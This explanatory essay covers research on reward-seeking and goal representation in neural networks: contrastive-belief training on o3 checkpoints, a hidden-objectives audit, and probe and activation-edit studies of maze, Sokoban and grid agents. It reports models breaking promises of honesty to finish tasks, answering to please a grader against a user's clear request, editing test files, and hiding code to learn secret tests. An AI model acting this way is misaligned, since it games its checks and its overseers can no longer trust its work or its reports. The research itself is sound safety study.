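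The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented the claim about the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been easiest, but the model might not have believed it or might have suspected a test. The documents described only what graders and people preferred, never how AI models responded, so the model had no example of the behaviour to imitate.

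The first claims were about harmless choices of Python style. A programmer can build a list in one line or with a loop, use single or double quotation marks, and write code that recovers from errors or stops at the first one. Neither option is always correct, so a model has little reason to favour one unless it believes somebody wants it.

The researchers first taught each model the preference of only one authority. This failed because a model could follow that preference in order to please someone else. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read documents about an invented European law that required one-line lists. It concluded that the leaders must want to obey the law, and wrote one-line lists. Similarly, a model whose only objective was to please users might adopt the grader's style because it inferred that users would like it too.

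So the researchers set the grader against somebody else. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one-line lists and users preferred loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f),

where R is the share of answers that use style f. If the first copy writes one-line lists 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. Since both copies read equal amounts of similar text, any general effect of reading about coding style should largely cancel out.

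For most comparisons, the researchers used the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because percentage points are misleading near 0 and 100 per cent. A rise from 50 to 59 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while a rise from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies them by 11.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the gaps for all three versions favoured the authority each was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and training the version to please users had moved it towards them on all four sets. A change in the gap between two related models is therefore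 better evidence than whether a single gap is positive.

### How far behaviour followed the beliefs

Højmark and colleagues made 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leaders or the invented European law. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was uneven, and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had moved in the grader's favour was only 17 per cent.

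The researchers then used the same method on honesty. In their test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if it promises never to use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The copies broke the promise this often:

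| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the second set of beliefs, the first set raised the odds of breaking the promise about twofold for the early checkpoint and about 68-fold for the late one. A simple goal can't explain the late checkpoint's behaviour. A model that only wanted to finish the task would usually have broken the promise under both sets of beliefs, and a reliably honest model would have kept it under both. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have broken the promise more often under the second set than under the first.

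Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed its behaviour little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a lot. We would expect this if the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. In the test with falsified safety logs, the difference between the two copies was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

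Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with a serious flaw that let the models edit the test files, which they learned to do. This training raised the average grader gap for one-line lists from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them. But rewarded cheating can't be the only cause of such sensitivity, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout the part of o3's training they studied.

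### Other explanations for the shift

The interventionist test requires the documents to affect behaviour only through the belief they teach. This is hard to guarantee, because training on them changes many parameters. Documents about the grader might also have been more convincing than those about users or leaders. That could bias the gap at any one checkpoint, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew, since all the checkpoints were trained on the same kinds of documents.

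Chance variation between copies is also too small to explain the largest differences. When the researchers trained five copies of a smaller model on overlapping samples of documents, the results differed by at most 6 percentage points, while the late checkpoint's two rates of promise-breaking were 78 points apart.

A more serious possibility is that later checkpoints were just better at remembering the documents while they worked. All the checkpoints could say what the grader preferred when asked directly, but the late checkpoint brought up the documents' claims more often during the tasks. Among the answers with the longest reasoning in ten of the tests, it mentioned those claims in about 11 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the early checkpoint.

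The researchers therefore recalculated the gaps using only answers whose written reasoning recalled a preference correctly and confused none. The gap in the grader's favour still grew, with an estimated probability of at least 99.7 per cent. But on each of those ten tests, at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers qualified, and on several none did. The check makes better memory a less likely explanation, but it uses too few answers to rule it out.

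What the models remember also affects how to describe their behaviour. When reasoning about style, they mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's. In one example, the late checkpoint recalls that graders like single quotation marks and uses them, without mentioning that OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones. Here it acts on a belief about its grader, but it isn't knowingly defying its developers. In another example, it recalls that the leaders forbid breaking commitments, reasons that the grader will run the tests, and breaks its promise. So the evidence that beliefs about graders affect behaviour is stronger than the evidence that models knowingly choose the grader over their developers.

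What a model can recall may depend on whom it was trained to please. After learning both preferences, the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leaders could state the invented law's preference only 27 per cent of the time. When it was trained on the same documents about the law without the competing documents about the leaders, it answered correctly every time.

When the researchers instead stated the preferences in the prompt, the grader gap didn't grow from the early to the late checkpoint, and in many comparisons it shrank. They reject this method partly because its results contradict their expectation that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, which is a weak reason because they set out to test that expectation. Their other reasons are better. Some models wrote that the stated preference looked like a trap, and the late checkpoint was generally worse at following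 instructions in prompts, which would shrink its gap regardless of how much it sought reward.

The results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints had no safety training. They are evidence about what reinforcement learning can do to a model, not about how the released o3 behaves.

### Pleasing a grader without valuing reward

The late checkpoint started keeping its promises because the documents changed what it believed about the grader, even though the real reward stayed the same. The parameters screen off past rewards but not this belief, because it is part of the model's present state.

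However, changing a belief doesn't show which desire it works with. Suppose a student hears that an examiner gives extra marks for neat handwriting, and she starts to write neatly. She may love high marks for their own sake, or need them to get a job. Or she may want to write a good essay and think that an experienced examiner knows what one looks like. In all three cases, changing her belief about the extra marks would change her handwriting.

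Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its parameters. A model might also use the grader's standard as a guide to what the task requires. When that standard conflicts with what users and leaders want, the result is harder to explain as an attempt to please those people, but the model could still regard the grader as the best judge of whether it had finished the task.

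Some behaviour fits that last explanation poorly. In an example from the researchers' blog post on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. Text elsewhere in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The user's request was clear, so the model didn't need the description of the grader to work out the task. The example was hand-picked, but this kind of behaviour was common in tests designed to elicit it. The early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of runs, but wrote about the grader in only 30 to 32 per cent.

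Even a model that answers 4 may want only to pass a test and not care about the reward that follows. Højmark and colleagues mention that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. That information would be as useful to a model that wanted only to pass as to one that wanted the reward. Testing Turner's prediction requires measuring whether a model would alter its own score, which the experiments with invented documents didn't do.

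A further experiment could keep the grader's preferences the same and change what the model believes about how its scores are used. One copy of the model would learn that developers use the scores to retrain it, and another that nobody uses them. A model that pleased the grader only to avoid retraining should stop trying to please it in the second case, whereas a model that valued approval for its own sake should continue. A model that used the grader as a guide to the task should also continue, but only until it learned that the grader often mistakes bad work for good.

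## Experiments that change the network's internal states

Training a model on invented documents can change its beliefs about its grader, but it also changes many parameters at once. Researchers can instead edit a network's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters, as in the example of the charging robot and the red bucket. They have tried this on real game-playing networks and on language models.

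An internal state is a good candidate for a represented goal if it meets four conditions:

- It encodes an outcome, such as being at the pad, and not only a movement, such as turning left.
- Editing it redirects what the network does.
- The new action suits the new outcome, so the edited robot heads for the red bucket and doesn't just drive in circles.
- This still happens in unfamiliar situations, for example when a wall blocks the direct route.

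Researchers can often check what information an internal state encodes by reading the activations, but they have to edit the state to find out whether the network uses that information.

### Probes and edits

A probe is a small program that predicts a fact from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run the network in many situations, record its activations and label each recording with the fact, such as whether the charging pad was on the left or the right. They train the probe to predict the labels, then test it on new recordings. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a linear probe uses two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and predicts "left" if the total is positive. If the activations are 3 and 1, the total is (2 × 3) − (1 × 1) = 5, so the probe predicts "left".

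An accurate probe shows that the network contains information about the pad's position, but not that the network uses it. The position changes the camera image, so traces of it might remain in the activations even if the robot steered by something else. The probe might also be computing the position itself, rather than reading out a result the network had already computed. To check for this, researchers can train a second probe on the raw image and compare the two probes' accuracy.

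Researchers can use the probe's weights to edit the activations. Subtracting twice the weights changes the activations from 3 and 1 to −1 and 3. The total is now −5, so the probe predicts "right". The researchers then let the network continue from the edited state. If the robot turns right, its behaviour depends on the state they edited. If it still turns left, either it doesn't use that state or it has another copy of the information. Researchers also try random edits of the same size, because any large disturbance might have changed the robot's direction.

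### Redirecting a maze-solver

An early experiment of this kind used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese. In about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese split from the other route, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a prediction based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps,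 which suggests that nearby cheese triggered the pursuit.

About halfway through the network, researchers found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. The researchers replaced these activations with ones recorded in other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, though not entirely, through the information they carried about the cheese's location.

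The researchers then set one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value at a chosen point on a channel's map. The network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. In small mazes with no cheese, the typical probability of each correct step towards the chosen square was about 0.65, or 0.70 when the researchers edited all 11 channels. At 0.65 per step, a network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong turn only about 1 per cent of the time. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

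It isn't clear whether the edit changed the network's goal or its perception. If someone moves a thirsty woman's glass, she reaches somewhere else but still wants a drink. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the activations associated with cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The channels encode a destination that the network uses to choose a route, so the network represents a goal in a modest sense, but the edits don't show that it represents cheese as worth having.

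### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned to play without a separate model for predicting the results of its moves.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if either ever happened. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect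 if the network was using the time to plan.

The researchers tested their edits on 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could take either. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" at squares along the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

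| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random edit | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random edit | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can make the network avoid it. The result for boxes in layer 3 is therefore especially convincing. The targeted edits also marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest.

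Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits in ordinary difficult levels. Their results show how far apart reading and steering can be:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
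| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but editing the activations it used hardly affected the network. Edits to a box's direction often failed when pushing the box that way would have trapped it against a wall. When the researchers counted any of the three alternative directions that didn't obviously trap the box, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent.

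In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan directly from individual channels without a probe. Erasing what 59 of these "path channels" had stored from earlier moves reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for 37 other channels. Erasing the same information from a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. They also found that the channels for the player's movement matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, which helps to explain why editing the player's direction had worked so rarely in the difficult levels.

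The network builds its plan using local rules that extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative activations at obstacles stop a route and erase its last few steps, so another can take its place. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large.

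These experiments are strong evidence that the network contains a plan and acts on it, but a plan is different from a goal. The edits by Bush and colleagues changed only the route, and the boxes still ended up on the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that when they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually made a better one and followed it, which a network with a fixed goal would also do.

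The channels that mark the target squares are better candidates for that goal, because the network builds its plans backwards from those squares. Researchers could edit those channels to mark an empty square and see whether the network pushes a box there. Even if it did, the network might lack a mesa-objective, because having one requires ranking possible plans by an explicit criterion. The 2024 study looked for a representation of each plan's value and didn't find one.

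### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked whether a language model represents its goal in a simple navigation task. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid written out in text, and the model had to move to a goal square one step at a time while avoiding walls. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like.

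The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards it. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected keys it didn't need, after training in which keys had been scarce. The model in this experiment had no such training, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from text that keys mean progress in games.

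The researchers trained probes to identify each square from the model's internal states as the player, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1 per cent of squares correctly and a small neural network 75.7 per cent. The probes placed the player and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had written out its reasoning, overall accuracy in classifying squares fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. However, a probe for planned moves predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time after the reasoning, up from 41.5 per cent before it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time at best, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

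The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map they had decoded. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because two of the four possible moves on an open grid often bring the player closer to the goal, so a random move would often count as correct on any map. The real grid also explained the model's moves better overall, with about 87 per cent correct on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded one.

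The study also included preliminary edits to the model's activations. The researchers ran the model on two versions of a 7 by 7 grid that differed in the position of the player or the goal and required different moves. They then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying them in all layers at once did change it, provided the researchers copied them where the text described the grid or just before the model gave its move. In a control test where both grids required the same move, none of the 144 attempts changed it.

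The edits to single layers failed, even though probes could read the goal's position from some of those layers. The edits to all layers succeeded, but their success is weak evidence about goals, because replacing everything the network has computed about a grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid. The study therefore shows that the model encodes the goal's approximate position, but it doesn't identify a particular state that makes the model go there.

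### An objective known in advance

In all these studies, the researchers had to infer the network's objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues instead trained a model to have an objective they had chosen. They first taught it that reward models mistakenly score certain behaviours highly, and then trained it to produce some of those behaviours. The model went on to produce others it had been taught about, although training had never reinforced them.

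Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. Their methods included analysing the model's activations, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and searching its training data. So outsiders can sometimes discover a trained objective, and the model's new behaviours show that the objective applied beyond the cases it had trained on. But identifying an objective doesn't require identifying the internal state that makes the model pursue it. A team could find the right description in the training data without finding a state that would redirect the model if edited.

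### Signals of success inside language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something like a reward signal inside language models. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and found that it needed the activations of fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer. They called these "value neurons". They also found "dopamine neurons", whose activations track the prediction error, δ, when a step of reasoning makes success more or less likely.

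Xu and colleagues tested whether the value neurons mattered by setting the most important 1 per cent to zero, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent, while zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6 per cent. Answers to factual questions hardly changed. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen neurons may have unusually large activations, which many other calculations could depend on. Even without that problem, the experiment wouldn't show that the neurons encode a goal, because zeroing any neurons the model needs to solve maths problems would also lower its accuracy.

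Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, changed a signal of this kind instead of removing it. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and is scored +1 or −1 after each paragraph it writes. They averaged the activations from just after a paragraph had met the rule and subtracted the average from just before. The result should represent being on the right track, as opposed to not being there yet. Adding it to the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, made the model more likely to continue with its approach to a maths problem, while subtracting it made the model backtrack more often.

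The researchers then trained 50 copies to pick a particular word from a list, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The share of trials in which the chosen word had the highest internal value rose from 21 to 36.2 per cent. The researchers told some of these copies to use their preferred word for names in a program, and those copies wrote fewer comments in the code, as Qwen did when the researchers raised the signal directly. Training for one preference had therefore affected unrelated work, apparently through an internal signal.

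But this signal doesn't determine what the model aims for. When Jiang and colleagues raised it for one of the options in a user's message, the model didn't choose that option more often. They conclude that the signal reflects the model's confidence in what it is already doing, not how desirable an option is. It helps the model decide whether to persist, whatever the task.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, changed what models chose. They described two meaningless "zones" to a model and, for one of them, added a pattern of activations associated with good or bad states. They then stopped adding the pattern and let the model choose a zone. Seven models favoured the zone if its pattern was associated with good states and avoided it if the pattern was associated with bad ones. The effect remained even when the text was identical in every condition and the pattern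 had affected only the model's stored record of that text. Stronger patterns had larger effects.

The preference was nearly absent in a model that hadn't yet been trained to act as a chatbot, and it emerged during direct preference optimisation. This suggests that training on preferences can teach a model to act on an internal signal of good and bad. Attaching the signal to either zone made the model favour that zone, so the signal isn't a goal by itself. Choosing between two zones doesn't require a plan, though. Zhou and Ackerman found that models don't work harder for outcomes they prefer, which is a reason to test whether a model would make an effort to reach the favoured zone.

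### Applying the four conditions

The table covers the studies that edited activations.

| Study | Encodes an outcome? | Does an edit redirect action? | Does the new action suit the new outcome? | Unfamiliar situations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues, maze | Yes, a destination | Often | Often, but less far from the usual route | Yes, for many destinations absent from training |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Mostly a route to the outcome | Yes | Yes, the network solves the level by the new route | Yes, in specially designed levels |
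| Arghal and colleagues, grid | Yes, roughly | Only with edits to all layers | Not established, since the test counted any change of move | Edits only on small grids |
| Xu and colleagues, value neurons | No, the chance of success | No, it damages reasoning | No | Similar neurons appear in several models |
| Jiang and colleagues, value axis | No, confidence | It changes persistence, not the choice of option | No new outcome | The signal works in maths and coding |
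| Berg and Kaiser, zones | A value attached to an outcome | Yes | Yes, in a simple choice | The effect appears in seven models |

The maze network comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The evidence of planning is much better for the Sokoban network, but researchers edited its routes, not the outcome those routes served.

### Edits that damage the network

An edit may put a network into a state that it would never enter by itself, and its reaction might then reveal little about how it normally works. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that strong edits could make the Sokoban network act at random. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) warns that disturbing a language model's internal representations can make its writing less fluent or its reasoning worse.

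The problem is most serious when an edit makes performance collapse, as zeroing the value neurons did. It is much less serious when an edit produces a new and competent action, because a damaged network might wander about or push a box into a corner, but it is unlikely to solve a puzzle by exactly the longer route the researchers chose. Random edits of the same size provide a further check.

Researchers can also make their edits less artificial. The maze experiment used activations that the network had produced in other mazes, though it had never combined them with the current maze. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) calculated the smallest change that would give the probe the desired reading. In the example with two activations, the smallest change that moves the total from 5 to −5 is to subtract twice each weight from its activation.

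An edit could also be misleading if it influences behaviour through a connection that the network doesn't normally use. Someone could make a car turn by pushing its front wheels sideways, but this wouldn't show that drivers steer that way. Erasing the state is a useful second test, because it should impair normal behaviour if the network depends on that state. The Sokoban network passes both tests, since editing the path channels changes its moves and erasing them makes it solve fewer levels.

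### One goal or many habits

A network might also seem to have a single goal because it has many small habits that usually lead to the same action. The maze network could have one habit of approaching nearby cheese and another of moving up and to the right. An explicit goal is useful mainly to a network that can search for ways to achieve it, so a small network may not need one.

The network in the 2024 Sokoban study has too few parameters to store a separate response to every possible level. It has about 1.3 million, while an open 8-by-8 board allows about 310 billion ways to place four boxes and four targets on different squares. The network could still have learned more general habits, such as "push the box towards the nearest target", which can apply to billions of levels.

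A better test is whether different actions depend on a shared state. If a hundred habits each relied on a separate detector for the target, changing one detector would affect only one habit. If they all relied on the same representation of the target's position, a single edit would redirect them all, and that representation would function as a goal even if each habit was simple. The maze network is between these two cases, because editing one activation often changed where it went, but the cheese also influenced its movement through parts of the network that the researchers hadn't found.

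Simple habits can also combine into a planner. Each rule in the Sokoban network does little more than extend a route by one square or stop it at a wall, but together the rules find routes through levels the network wasn't trained on. Finding that a network consists of small rules therefore doesn't rule out that it has a goal, just as a chess program can plan even though it consists of simple instructions.

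The evidence for several separate tendencies is stronger in the maze network. Mini and colleagues could weaken its pursuit of cheese by subtracting one pattern of activations, and strengthen its tendency to head for the corner by adding another. Doing both at once produced both effects. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals that researchers can adjust separately, although training rewarded it only for reaching the cheese.
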